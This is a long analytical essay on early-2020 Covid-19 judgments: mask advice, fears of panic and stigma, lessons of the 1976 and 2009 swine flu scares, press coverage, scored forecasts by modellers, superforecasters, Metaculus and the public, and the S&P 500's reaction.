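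Adams had one very good reason: hospitals were running out of masks. In Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes that he expected to find that officials had invented the advice to protect supplies, but found that the CDC had been saying the same thing for ten years, through SARS and swine flu. There were few good trials of masks, and most concerned influenza. Alexander complains that officials treated "nobody has proved that this works" as if it meant "this does not work".

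Sandman had avoided that mistake on 31 January. He saw little reason to wear a mask in North America yet, but he thought masks might turn out to be useful and that buying some just in case was "provident, not panicky". Later trials found modest or uncertain benefits when the general public wore masks, so Adams was right to doubt that they would help much. But he could have said only that masks were scarce and that nurses needed them first. By saying that masks did not work, he made the April reversal look like an admission that officials had misled people.

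### Panic does more harm than the virus

In mid-February, when Covid-19 had killed about 1,300 people, Powell (2020), a hospital paediatrician, wrote that the disease worried him but added, "irrational people worry me more". He had some reason to worry about them, because during the SARS outbreak frightened people around the world had cancelled flights and closed businesses.

*The most dangerous thing about coronavirus is the hysteria* (2020), a column excerpted by the American site Hot Air, took the argument further. It claimed that people were confusing precaution with risk, and that if China had not taken such dramatic steps "we wouldn't be half as worried". That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the worry was a mistake. Sealing off a city of 11 million people and closing its factories does great harm, so although the government could have been overreacting, the lockdown was some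 of the best public evidence of how serious Chinese officials thought the disease was.

People who warned against panic rarely pointed to anyone who was panicking. Sandman used to ask journalists who called him about panic whether they knew anyone who was, and they always said no. He used "panic" to mean doing something harmful because your emotions are out of control, so a shopper waiting patiently in line at Tesco to stock up on food did not count. He thought a short spell of exaggerated worry was useful because it let people rehearse for what might be coming.

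### Alarm feeds prejudice

The New York Times columnist Farhad Manjoo wrote "Beware the Pandemic Panic", which KFF listed in its press digest for 29 January. Manjoo feared what panic about a foreign virus would do to marginalised people, and praised Trump's "measured response". Malik (2020), in *Pandemics threaten more than our health*, quoted a sociologist on the "plagues of fear, panic, suspicion and stigma" that follow a new disease. Politicians acted on the same concern. According to Hot Air's *Conservative pundits weren't the only ones to get the pandemic wrong* (2020), officials in New York urged people to ignore their fears and come to the Lunar New Year parade in Chinatown, and Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, did much the same in San Francisco.

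The reassurers were right about the prejudice, and people of Asian descent did suffer harassment in the following months. Avoiding Chinatown made no sense either, since geneticists later found that most of the virus circulating in New York had come from Europe. But whether people will mistreat their neighbours has no bearing on whether a virus will spread, and anyone could have seen that in January. Officials could have condemned harassment and prepared for an epidemic at the same time. By 4 March, *Coronavirus Is What You Get When You Ignore Science* (Manjoo, 2020) was asking readers to "pray for the precautionary principle".

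In *Missing the Revolution with Covid-19*, published by the Society for Cultural Anthropology, the anthropologist Katherine Mason gives a frank account of how the two questions became mixed up. She had spent more than a year with public health workers in China, studying how they prepared for epidemics after SARS. In January she told reporters that the world was overreacting. She also said, correctly, that Wuhan was underreporting its cases and that Chinese people abroad would face abuse. But after years of criticising racist coverage of Chinese epidemics, she assumed that this story would end as the earlier ones had. So she brushed off warnings from colleagues and played down the photographs Chinese friends sent her.

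### Past scares came to nothing

Mason, like many others, was thinking of SARS, bird flu and the swine flu of 2009. Lawrence Gostin, who directs a health law institute at Georgetown University, told the Los Angeles Times that there had been "a lot of fire alarms with no fire", and admitted that he too had underestimated the virus at first. The swine flu alarms of 1976 and 2009 show how a false alarm could harm the officials who raised it.

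In 1976, tests at Fort Dix indicated that as many as 230 soldiers had caught the new swine flu, so it was clearly passing from person to person. It also resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed more than half a million Americans. In March, Sencer told his superiors that there was a "strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic the next winter. As his message moved up through the government, the uncertainty disappeared. The health secretary wrote to the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country, and Congress soon provided $135 million.

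The virus did not spread beyond the base, but vaccination began in October anyway. Doctors linked the vaccine to roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Few people would have objected to that risk in a pandemic.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the affair for the next health secretary. One of their chief criticisms was that officials decided more in March than they needed to, by committing to inject everybody at the same time as they ordered the vaccine. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak, as Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, was recommending by the summer of 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg did not blame Sencer for taking the virus seriously.

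The 2009 alarm began in April, when a new H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico. Richard Besser, then acting head of CDC, asked leading modellers to rate its likely severity from one to five. He told Columbia Journalism Review that they answered three, with a range from one to five, which meant anything from a very mild flu season to a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In Britain, the health secretary Andy Burnham warned that there could be over 100,000 cases a day. Spiked's *An epidemic of doomsday forecasts* (2020) still cited that figure as a criticism of modellers. The government's worst case was 65,000 British deaths.

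British officials estimated about 110,000 cases a week at the summer peak, and fewer than 500 people in the country had died by the following spring. About 285,000 people died worldwide, fewer than ordinary flu usually kills.

The mockery had begun long before anyone knew this. The Guardian columnist Simon Jenkins wrote "We have gone demented" on 29 April 2009, when two Britons were mildly ill. Slattery (2009) reproduced the passage the same day in *Swine flu*. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, but an official British inquiry called the country's response proportionate. Jenkins turned out to be right, but two mild cases weren't enough evidence for his view when the best modellers in the world couldn't rule out a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918.

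This history gave people a fair reason to start out doubtful in January 2020. It became a much worse reason as figures for the new virus came in. McNeil's article of 2 February already contained the relevant comparison:

| Disease | Confirmed cases | Period | Share of known patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 8,098 | Nine months | About 10% |
| MERS, a related disease | About 2,500 | Almost eight years | About a third |
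| The new coronavirus | 14,000, up from about 50 | Three weeks | About 2% |

The new virus had already caused far more cases than SARS ever did, which counted against expecting another SARS. It was also unlikely to be as mild as the 2009 flu, which killed about 0.02% of the people it infected. Models put the true number of coronavirus infections at 100,000 or more, and just over 300 people had died, which gives a death rate of about 0.3%, fifteen times the 2009 rate. This estimate is crude, because there might have been many more infections, and some people who were already infected had yet to die.

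Matt Ridley's *Coronavirus is the wolf on the loose* shows that a sceptic could take past scares into account and still change his mind. Ridley, a science writer, had spent almost 40 years debunking alarms and had refused to panic over bird flu, swine flu, SARS or Ebola. He concluded that Covid-19 was a real danger, or at least might become one.

### What the newspapers were printing

Some of the press reported the danger early, though collections of embarrassing headlines give the impression that none of it did. City Journal, a conservative magazine, went too far when it argued that the American media had failed "systemically, to sound the alarm" in January, February and early March. On 2 February, McNeil reported in the New York Times that many of the world's leading experts thought a pandemic was now likely. Fauci told him that the virus "almost certainly is going to be a pandemic" and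 that he didn't know whether it would be catastrophic. Peter Piot, who ran the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, was "increasingly alarmed". McNeil also quoted WHO's head of emergencies, who thought that countries could still contain the virus.

Other outlets had carried similar warnings even earlier, including Scientific American's *Experts Warn of Possible Sustained Global Spread of New Coronavirus* in late January. The Washington Post published three different messages in three days. On 30 January it ran "The next pandemic is coming. We're not prepared for it." by Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC. The next day it ran a column on why our brains make the virus seem scarier than it is, and on 1 February it told Americans that flu was a much bigger threat "for now".

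The Bulwark, which collected many of these examples, was defending the press against Trump's supporters, and it picked headlines that suited its argument, as the critics did. Neither side counted articles, so neither can say which message most readers saw. But someone who read widely in the first week of February would have known that serious people expected a pandemic.

Even so, the tone was more soothing than the evidence justified, and the Vox writer Kelsey Piper later explained how that happened. On 6 February she had told readers not to scold people for worrying, but added that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely. In March she wrote that she "didn't want to sound alarmist" or get ahead of health officials. She had wanted to pass on what scientists were saying, but they were also trying not to sound alarmist, so each group was matching the other's tone.

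### Fauci's defence

At the end of 2020, Fauci defended the experts who had played down the virus. He told the Los Angeles Times that nobody could have known in January how dangerous it would become, and that it was reasonable to expect something like SARS or MERS. He said health agencies lose credibility if they treat every new germ as a national disaster. He also asked what people would have done if officials had told them to shut down the country over three or four cases.

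Fauci is surely right that they would have refused. His point about January is mostly fair too, but it does not cover February, since by February 2 he was telling a newspaper that a pandemic was almost certain. Credibility is a real concern after 1976, and psychologists have run experiments on how much trust false alarms destroy. But false reassurance can also destroy trust, as the reversal on masks did.

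The main weakness of the defence is that it ignores the options between saying little and closing the country. Jeremy Konyndyk, who had worked on disaster relief in the Obama administration, called on 4 February for worst-case preparations in hospitals. Rick Bright had already asked for masks. Officials could have let doctors test patients who had not been to China. In *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, Harford (2020) distinguishes reserves that are expensive to keep, such as spare doctors, from those that are not, and finds it hard to explain why countries had so few masks and so little testing capacity after a string of near misses. The US government had handed out much of its N95 stock in 2009 and never properly replaced it.

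The government could have done all of this without frightening anyone, and if the virus had faded, it would have had a lot of masks to use the next time. Officials could also have been honest without making a confident prediction. In 2009 Besser told reporters that CDC was worried, that it did not know whether the new flu would cause a pandemic and that its advice would probably change. He had nothing to retract when the pandemic turned out to be mild.

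Preparation would not have stopped the epidemic. Masks were scarce worldwide by February, and the CDC's first test kits were faulty. Preparing for every outbreak also costs money, and most of that spending will turn out to have been unnecessary. Fauci's own institute spent the money anyway. It had developed a SARS vaccine that went into cold storage when that epidemic ended. In January 2020, as soon as China published the genetic sequence of the new virus, his colleague Barney Graham began work on another vaccine, before the team knew how to pay for it. "Don't worry about the money," Fauci told them. "I'll find it." By the end of the year, Americans were receiving two vaccines that drew on that work.

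## Forecasts from early 2020, scored

Fauci's claim that nobody could have known in January how dangerous the virus would become is hard to test, because hardly anyone on either side had put a number on the danger. But from late January, some disease modellers, paid forecasters and visitors to prediction websites, along with a few professors, made numerical forecasts. Most of these were too low. The errors were mainly about how far the virus would spread, and much less about how deadly it was.

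### Thirteen weeks of forecasts by disease modellers

Between 18 February and 11 May 2020, Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed infectious disease modellers every week about the American epidemic. They approached 72 people, of whom 41 took part, with 15 to 22 answering each survey. In the first survey, according to McAndrew's slides, they asked whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April. On 29 March it had 139,061.

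For most questions in the early surveys, each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest possible number. McAndrew and Reich turned the three numbers into a triangular probability curve, which peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at the two ends. They then averaged the experts' curves with equal weights, which statisticians call a linear pool. With *E* experts, the pooled probability of an outcome *x* is

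*f*(*x*) = [*f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*) + … + *f*_E(*x*)] / *E*

They graded the results with the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the true outcome. A forecaster who gave it 10% scores −2.3, one who gave it 1% scores −4.6, and a perfect score is zero.

Pooling forecasts protects a group from the harshest penalty under this rule. On 16 and 17 March, 18 modellers predicted the number of American cases on 29 March. For 15 of them, the true count was higher than the largest number they had thought possible, so each would have scored minus infinity. The pooled forecast still gave the true count a small probability, because the other three modellers had allowed for it.

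The modellers' main task each week was to predict the number of confirmed cases by the coming Sunday. In the first four surveys, the pool's median was 51% too low on average. American cases doubled about every three and a half days in late March, so a forecast with that error would have been about half a week out of date. Over the other nine surveys, the average error was 2.5%, which somewhat understates the typical error because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Those nine include the survey of 16 and 17 March, in which the pool's 80% interval for 22 March ran from 7,061 to 24,180, well below the actual count of 33,404.

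All thirteen of the pool's 90% intervals did contain the true number. Both results can be right, because a 90% interval is wider than an 80% one. McAndrew and Reich suspect their intervals were too wide, but thirteen out of thirteen is weak evidence of that, because thirteen perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would all contain the true number about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ = 0.25).

Some of the error in the March forecasts came from the growth in testing. The United States was running 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day when the modellers made their predictions on 17 March, and 100,000 a day by 29 March (Hot Air, 2020). Anyone who expected testing to stay slow would have predicted few confirmed cases, however fast they thought the virus was spreading. When the modellers made new predictions on 23 and 24 March, they forecast 117,000 cases for 29 March, which was 16% too low.

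On 21 March, Axios' *Even the best coronavirus scenario is terrible* (2020) cited the earlier forecast in response to readers who found the coverage overdramatic. Experts had expected between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by the end of the month. By the next day, the count was already three times the low end of that range.

Individual modellers did worse than the pool. McAndrew and Reich compared them with an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who spreads probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers that any expert gave. In the first five surveys, the typical expert predicted cases worse than this benchmark did. The benchmark was harder to beat than it sounds, because its upper limit came from the most extreme expert, and in a fast-growing epidemic that was the most useful number in the survey. No expert was reliably better than the rest, so giving more weight to people with good records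 did not improve the pool much.

The modellers did much better at long range. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that compiled state figures, recorded 336,802. The pool's central estimates in five surveys ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. All were too low, but every interval contained the outcome. Some intervals were very wide, and the one from 16 March started at 6,000. That survey was of little use for getting a single number, but a hospital administrator could have learned from it that more than 100,000 deaths were more likely than not.

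### British experts and the British public

In April 2020 Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) put the same four questions to 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public. Their paper, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, counts anyone with a relevant job as an expert. The researchers found the experts through social media, and the group included 65 statisticians and 44 mathematical modellers but only 19 epidemiologists. Nearly everyone answered between 7 and 12 April, when Britain had been in lockdown for more than two weeks.

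| Outcome by the end of 2020 | Public (median) | Experts (median) | Best later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 20,000 | 30,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 250,000 | 4 million | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 40 | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 50 | 10 | 4.55 |

The official British death toll passed the experts' forecast for the whole year on 6 May, less than a month after the survey. In a German survey that Recchia and colleagues cite, participants predicted in mid-March how many Germans would die of Covid-19 by the end of the year. The actual death toll passed their median prediction 16 days later.

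The British public thought the virus was more than three times as deadly as it was. They still predicted too few deaths, because they expected only one twenty-fifth of the infections that occurred. So people who told the public that the disease was mild were correcting the wrong mistake. The experts estimated the British death rate well but underestimated infections by a third. In the table, only the deaths were counted directly. The other "true" figures depend on death rates that a team at Imperial College London estimated in October 2020.

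Recchia and colleagues also asked everyone for a range they were 75% sure would contain the answer. Someone who judged their own uncertainty well should have been right about three times out of four. The experts averaged 1.8 out of four and the public 0.5. For deaths, 36% of the experts' ranges contained the outcome, as did 10% of the public's. Members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did only slightly better than the rest, at 16%. The order of the questions may have made everyone look more overconfident than they were, because people who have just named a single number tend to give a range close to it.

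### Two hundred thousand cases by 20 March

Good Judgment, a firm that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, collects forecasts from a public website, Good Judgment Open, which anyone can join, and from a professional panel of superforecasters. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 1 or 2% in tournaments that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015, or by excelling on the public site since then.

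On 28 January the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked how many cases WHO would have reported by 20 March. The latest figure at the time was 2,798. The question, *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), offered five ranges, divided at 10,000, 25,000, 100,000 and 200,000. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March, so the highest range was correct.

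Going from 2,798 to 200,000 in 52 days takes 6.2 doublings, or one every 8.4 days. But this average combines two epidemics that behaved quite differently. The figures below for the first two dates come from WHO, and the rest come from Johns Hopkins University.

| Date | China | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 7,736 | 82 | 7,818 |
| 20 February | about 74,700 | about 1,100 | about 75,700 |
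| 2 March | about 80,000 | 9,170 | 89,197 |
| Mid-March | about 81,000 | about 88,000 | about 169,000 |

China's case count rose steeply and then almost stopped rising. On 17 February, WHO began counting patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, which accounts for part of the rise. Lacina (2020) reported in *CDC advises against gatherings of 50 or more* that the rest of the world overtook China in mid-March.

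People have cited the superforecasters' work on this question as both a failure and a triumph. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that on 20 February they gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases, and he took this as evidence that even the best forecasters had missed the pandemic. Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* cites the same 3% and adds that the superforecasters saw no reason to change it two weeks later. But Law's (2020) Time article, *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, counts the question as a success. In early February the superforecasters had predicted between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by 20 March, and the world reached 200,000 one day before the deadline. Two years later, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Post-COVID Reopening* (2022) still quoted Time's praise.

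Both accounts describe the professional panel, not the 831 people who answered on the public site. The site's final figure for the public group, 100% on the correct answer, dates from the day the question closed. Everyone could look up the result by then, so the figure doesn't show what they believed in February.

Law judged the panel by how close it came. There were about 25,000 cases in early February, so the panel was predicting at least a fourfold rise while others were still writing that flu was the real danger. Alexander judged the panel by the probability it gave to what happened, which was 3%. A 3% chance might still have been worth acting on, but as a forecast it scores 0.94 on the Brier scale, where 1 is the worst possible score.

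The choice of scoring rule makes the same difference. In Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a weekly bulletin from a political risk consultancy, the superforecaster panel's 13 March forecast gave 86% to between 100,000 and 200,000 cases and 13% to more. That scores 0.75 if every wrong answer is equally wrong. But tournaments often give partial credit for picking the answer next to the right one. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) did this in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* by scoring each dividing line between answers separately and taking the average. The panel was right about the first three lines and badly wrong about the fourth, so its score improves to 0.19 under this method. Predicting that the count would pass 100,000 took some skill in early February, but by 13 March it had already passed the first three lines,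 so the partial credit reflects no skill.

The 3% was more reasonable on 20 February than it looks now. China had nearly stopped adding cases, so the rest of the world would have had to go from about 1,100 cases to almost 120,000 in four weeks, doubling every 4.1 days. More than half of the 1,100 were on the *Diamond Princess*. Without the ship, the count outside China had been doubling every eight or nine days, and at that pace the world total would have been near 90,000. But most countries were testing only travellers, and several teams had estimated that the virus could double in four days or less without control measures. A forecaster who took both facts seriously might have said 10 or 15%.

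The panel made a worse mistake over the next two weeks by not raising its forecast. On 2 March there were 9,170 cases outside China, over eight times as many as on 20 February, so cases had been doubling every three and a half days. Even if the doubling time had lengthened to four and a half days, the world total would have passed 200,000 by 19 March. Yet the panel's confidence in the 100,000 to 200,000 range peaked in early March, at 96%.

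On 13 March the bulletin noted that WHO's count had risen by about 7,000 in a day and made a linear projection of around 190,000 by the deadline. If cases outside China had kept doubling every 3.8 days, the total would have been about 270,000. WHO reported about 234,000 on 20 March, roughly midway between the two, but only the exponential projection was correctly above 200,000. The bulletin did warn that faster spread and wider testing could easily push the count past 200,000.

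In the Future of Life Institute's *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* (April 2020), de Neufville, one of the superforecasters, said that people are terrible at thinking about exponential growth and admitted that this was true "to some extent" of superforecasters too. He thought a computer that just fitted an exponential curve would have had no trouble forecasting a week or two ahead. He was harsher about the modellers in McAndrew's surveys, some of whom had given a 5 or 10% chance to outcomes he considered practically impossible, because they required daily positive tests to fall from about 25,000 to 2,000 within a week.

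### Questions with the right answer missing

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make one. It opened its first question on the virus on 19 January, when China had confirmed fewer than 300 cases. Forecasters on *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020) predicted how many people would catch it before 2021. The question had an upper limit of 100,000, so they could not specify a higher number, such as ten million. When it closed on 10 February, the 73 forecasters together gave a 79% chance that the number would be above the limit. They were right, but by then estimates from models already showed 100,000 or more infections in China alone.

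On 27 January Metaculus opened a replacement, *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), with a range from 50,000 to 1 billion. It closed on 28 March with a median forecast of 331 million. The true figure was above 1 billion, so this question's upper limit was also too low, though forecasters had given that outcome a 29% chance. Much of Europe was in lockdown by late March, so the closing forecast is not evidence of foresight in January.

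The site's early forecasts of deaths are more revealing. One user noted in early February that the median forecast for deaths worldwide by the end of the year had recently risen from about 3,500 to slightly over 10,000. Countries reported about 1.8 million by then. But the median doesn't show how unsure the forecasters were. They also gave a 2 or 3% chance to more than 100 million deaths, which was far too pessimistic.

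Forecasters on two short-range Metaculus questions were still expecting too many cases in China and too few everywhere else. On a question by the Metaculus user Tamay (2020), the median forecast on 1 March for total cases the next day was 94,100, which was 5% too high. With one day to go, the median on Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020) was 7,850, which was 14% too low.

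Good Judgment Open also set its range of answers too low. On 21 February, when about 2,000 people had died, it asked forecasters for the death toll on 1 June in *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). The highest answer available was "more than 5,500", and WHO's count passed that on 15 March, eleven weeks before the forecast date. Sell and colleagues, who ran a 15-month forecasting contest at Johns Hopkins University, concluded that several of their questions should also have offered higher ranges.

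Whoever writes a question has to guess which answers are plausible, so setting a low limit is a kind of forecast, but no one scores it. A low limit also makes the forecasters look better, because someone who chose "more than 5,500" deaths gets full marks whether she expected 6,000 or 300,000.

Despite its limits, the Johns Hopkins contest is good evidence that combining people's forecasts improves predictions about disease. The contest, which ended in March 2020, had 562 volunteers and 61 questions on 19 diseases. The typical participant did no better than someone who assigned every possible answer an equal probability. The combined forecast had about half the error of that baseline and beat every individual. Sell and colleagues say the crowd correctly predicted the explosive growth of Covid-19, but they have not published the data behind this claim.

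### Individual predictions, low and high

On 16 March, Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, predicted in an essay for the Hoover Institution that about 500 Americans would die. He thought the virus would weaken as it spread. The country passed 500 deaths about a week later. Epstein then said that the number was an error and should have been 5,000, which the country passed in the first days of April.

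John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University known for exposing weak medical research, made a more careful argument the next day in Stat. His main point was that governments were taking drastic decisions with very poor data. As an illustration, he supposed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus and that 0.3% of those would die:

330 million × 0.01 × 0.003 ≈ 10,000 deaths

American deaths passed 10,000 around 6 April. CDC later estimated that 83 million Americans, a quarter of the population, had caught the virus by the end of 2020, about 25 times as many as Ioannidis had assumed. That estimate implies that about 0.4% of those infected died, which is fairly close to the rate he assumed. He had not called 10,000 deaths a forecast, and he mentioned far worse possibilities in the same essay, but many readers remembered only the reassuring number.

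Other forecasts were too high. In mid-February Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told the Wall Street Journal that a pandemic was likely and that, if one happened, 40 to 70% of the world's people would probably catch the virus within a year. The Daily Kos article *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19, but is the actual number* called the statement "pretty terrifying". Researchers later estimated that the share infected reached 44% only in November 2021. Lipsitch was right about the pandemic, which mattered most in February, but he overestimated how fast the virus would spread, and he lowered his estimate within weeks.

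In early March, the education writer Bryan Alexander passed on a calculation that American hospitals would run out of beds in May. They would run out on 4 May if 20% of cases needed a bed, and on 22 May if only 2.5% did. This eightfold difference in severity moved the date by just 18 days, or three doublings of six days each. The arithmetic was correct and showed clearly why it hardly mattered whether the disease was mild. But the country as a whole never ran out of beds, because by May most Americans had spent weeks at home and cases had stopped doubling.

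Another high forecast came from Lancaster University in late January, when researchers thought Wuhan could have more than 190,000 cases within two weeks, according to the UW Department of Global Health. The official count for the city was then still under 10,000. The forecast is hard to mark as wrong, since most infected people in Wuhan were never tested, and other modellers estimated about 76,000 infections there by 25 January.

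### Imperial College's scenarios

The most famous numbers of the period were conditional estimates, not forecasts. On 16 March Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report on what different policies would do in Britain and the United States. They estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor the public did anything, which they called unlikely. They assumed that about 81% of people would catch the virus and 0.9% of those would die. As a rough check, those rates give about 480,000 deaths among Britain's 66 million people.

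The report also projected that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting the elderly would roughly halve the deaths. Keeping deaths in the thousands or tens of thousands would require restrictions on the whole population, reimposed repeatedly until a vaccine arrived.

Critics soon treated the half million as a failed prediction. On 25 March, two days after Britain locked down, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000, and some commentators said he had retracted his model. But the lower figure was for a different scenario, with the lockdown in place. It was much closer to a forecast, because Britain was following that policy. It was also far too low, as over 75,000 people in Britain had died of Covid by the end of the year.

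Nobody can check the figure of 510,000 deaths directly, since no country carried on as normal, but its inputs can be checked. In October, Imperial estimated that 1.18% of infections in Britain were fatal, so the 0.9% it used in March was, if anything, too low. The scenario also assumed that people would not change their behaviour, which Ferguson's team knew was unrealistic. It was therefore useful for comparing policies but not for predicting what would happen.

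A conditional forecast is easier to score if it covers each policy that a government might choose. McAndrew and Reich did this on 4 May, when they asked their modellers how many new cases a day Texas would report in mid-June. Their pooled forecast was 1,358 if the state kept loosening its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas kept loosening them, so only the first number can be scored, and it was 23% too low.

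### Who did better, and which way the errors leaned

Deaths are the fairest way to compare the long-range forecasts, because death counts depend less on testing than case counts do. The last column shows the factor by which each forecast was too low.

| Date in 2020 | Forecaster | Country | Deaths forecast | Deaths recorded in 2020 | Recorded ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Epstein, as corrected | US | 5,000 | 336,802 | 67 |
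| 16–17 March | McAndrew and Reich's modellers | US | 195,000 | 336,802 | 1.7 |
| 17 March | Ioannidis's illustration | US | 10,000 | 336,802 | 34 |
| 25 March | Ferguson, with lockdown | UK | 20,000 at most | 75,346 | 3.8 |
| Late March | A model the US government used | US | 81,000 | 336,802 | 4.2 |
| 7–12 April | British public | UK | 20,000 | 75,346 | 3.8 |
| 7–12 April | British experts | UK | 30,000 | 75,346 | 2.5 |
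| 4–5 May | Metaculus | US | 197,000 | 336,802 | 1.7 |
| 4–5 May | McAndrew and Reich's modellers | US | 256,000 | 336,802 | 1.3 |

Pooled forecasts from disease modellers were the most accurate at predicting months ahead. Their mid-March forecast was as accurate as the one Metaculus users made seven weeks later with far more information. Until mid-March, the modellers' forecasts for the next week or two were poor, and the superforecasters' were no better. Generalists may have had the edge at short range later in the spring, since Recchia and colleagues mention that Metaculus users appear to have beaten modellers on several questions. Tetlock told Law in June that the experts had been very good at warning of the basic danger, while talented amateurs were quicker to adjust to the news. Tetlock's firm sells forecasts by talented amateurs, but his account fits these results.

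No one can say who forecast best in January and early February, when good forecasts would have been most useful. McAndrew's first survey was not until 18 February, and the superforecasters and the modellers never answered the same question that month.

All nine forecasts in the table were too low, but they are not nine separate pieces of evidence, because a single surprise, such as the size of the winter wave, could make them all miss in the same direction. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, forecasts erred on the high side. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts in which only 37% came within 50% of the true death toll, and four of seven "best case" predictions were still too high. The CDC warned that year of a million cases, but there were about 30,000.

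In both epidemics, forecasters were slow to anticipate changes in how fast the disease spread. The Ebola forecasts and the hospital calculation of March 2020 projected exponential growth past the point where people brought the spread under control. In February and early March 2020, forecasters saw China's curve flatten and gave too little weight to the outbreaks just starting elsewhere. Some superforecasters were later too pessimistic about vaccines. When Fauci said in May that there was a good chance of having one by the end of the year, the superforecaster Steve Roth told Law that he expected one in the middle of 2021. The first Americans outside a trial received theirs on 14 December 2020.

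## Who reacted first: markets, the public and online communities

In early 2020, many people who published no forecasts still left dated evidence of what they expected when they answered polls, bought masks, posted on websites or sold shares. This section starts with share prices, because investors who misjudge a danger lose money.

### American share prices

The S&P 500, an index of 500 leading US companies, dipped about 3% in late January as the virus reached more countries, then recovered and set a record on 19 February. The closing levels below come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED data series *S&P 500*.

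| Date | S&P 500 at close | Compared with 19 February |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 3,230.78 | −4.6% |
| 17 January 2020 | 3,329.62 | −1.7% |
| 31 January | 3,225.52 | −4.7% |
| 19 February | 3,386.15 | – |
| 24 February | 3,225.89 | −4.7% |
| 28 February | 2,954.22 | −12.8% |
| 17 March | 2,529.19 | −25.3% |
| 23 March | 2,237.40 | −33.9% |
| 18 August | 3,389.78 | +0.1% |

The pandemic bear market in the S&P 500 was the fastest on record, as Choe, Veiga and Troise reported in *S&P 500 hits a new record, erasing last of pandemic losses* (2020). Bear markets, which are falls of at least 20%, take an average of 19.6 months to reach the bottom, but this one took just over a month.

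The index doesn't show which companies investors were worried about. Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, studied companies from a list of the 3,000 largest in the United States, leaving out banks and other financial firms. They first removed the part of each share's movement that the whole market could explain:

abnormal return = share's return − α − β × market's return

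Both returns are net of the interest on one-month government debt. β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return apart from market movements. Ramelli and Wagner estimated α and β from 2019 prices, then compared companies within the same industry. Each figure below is the difference in abnormal return associated with a one-standard-deviation difference between companies.

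| Company has more | 21 January to 21 February | 24 February to 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of trade with China in its annual report | 1.7% lower | No clear effect |
| Debt | Little effect | 4.1% lower |
| Cash | Little effect | 3.3% higher |

For a month, investors treated the virus mainly as a problem for companies that traded with China or other foreign countries. Then they began to ask which companies could survive a recession at home. *Volatility and the Cross-Section of Real Estate Equity Returns during Covid-19* reports that Alfaro and colleagues also found that companies with more debt reacted more strongly to the epidemic.

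Shares in companies with ties to China had already done slightly worse than others between 2 and 17 January. Ramelli and Wagner suggest that sophisticated investors may have acted on early news from Wuhan, since a trade deal that the US and China signed on 15 January should have helped exporters. The evidence for this is thin, because the two governments had announced the deal in December, so share prices may have risen in advance, and no company discussed the virus on a call with investors until United Airlines did on 22 January.

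### Two readings of the February record

Many people concluded that investors had ignored public information. The blogger Jacob Falkovich wrote in *Seeing the Smoke* (27 February 2020) that traders would rather miss out on billions of dollars than look weird. By the day the stock market hit its record high, the New York Times had reported that many leading experts expected a pandemic, and the *Diamond Princess* had shown how easily the virus spread.

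The other reading is that investors thought, with good reason, that a disaster was possible but unlikely. Suppose they knew that a severe pandemic would cut share prices by 34%. If they gave it a 10% probability, prices should have been 3.4% lower, which is about the size of the January dip and small enough for good news elsewhere to offset. If they gave it a 50% probability, prices should have been 17% lower, which is hard to reconcile with a record high.

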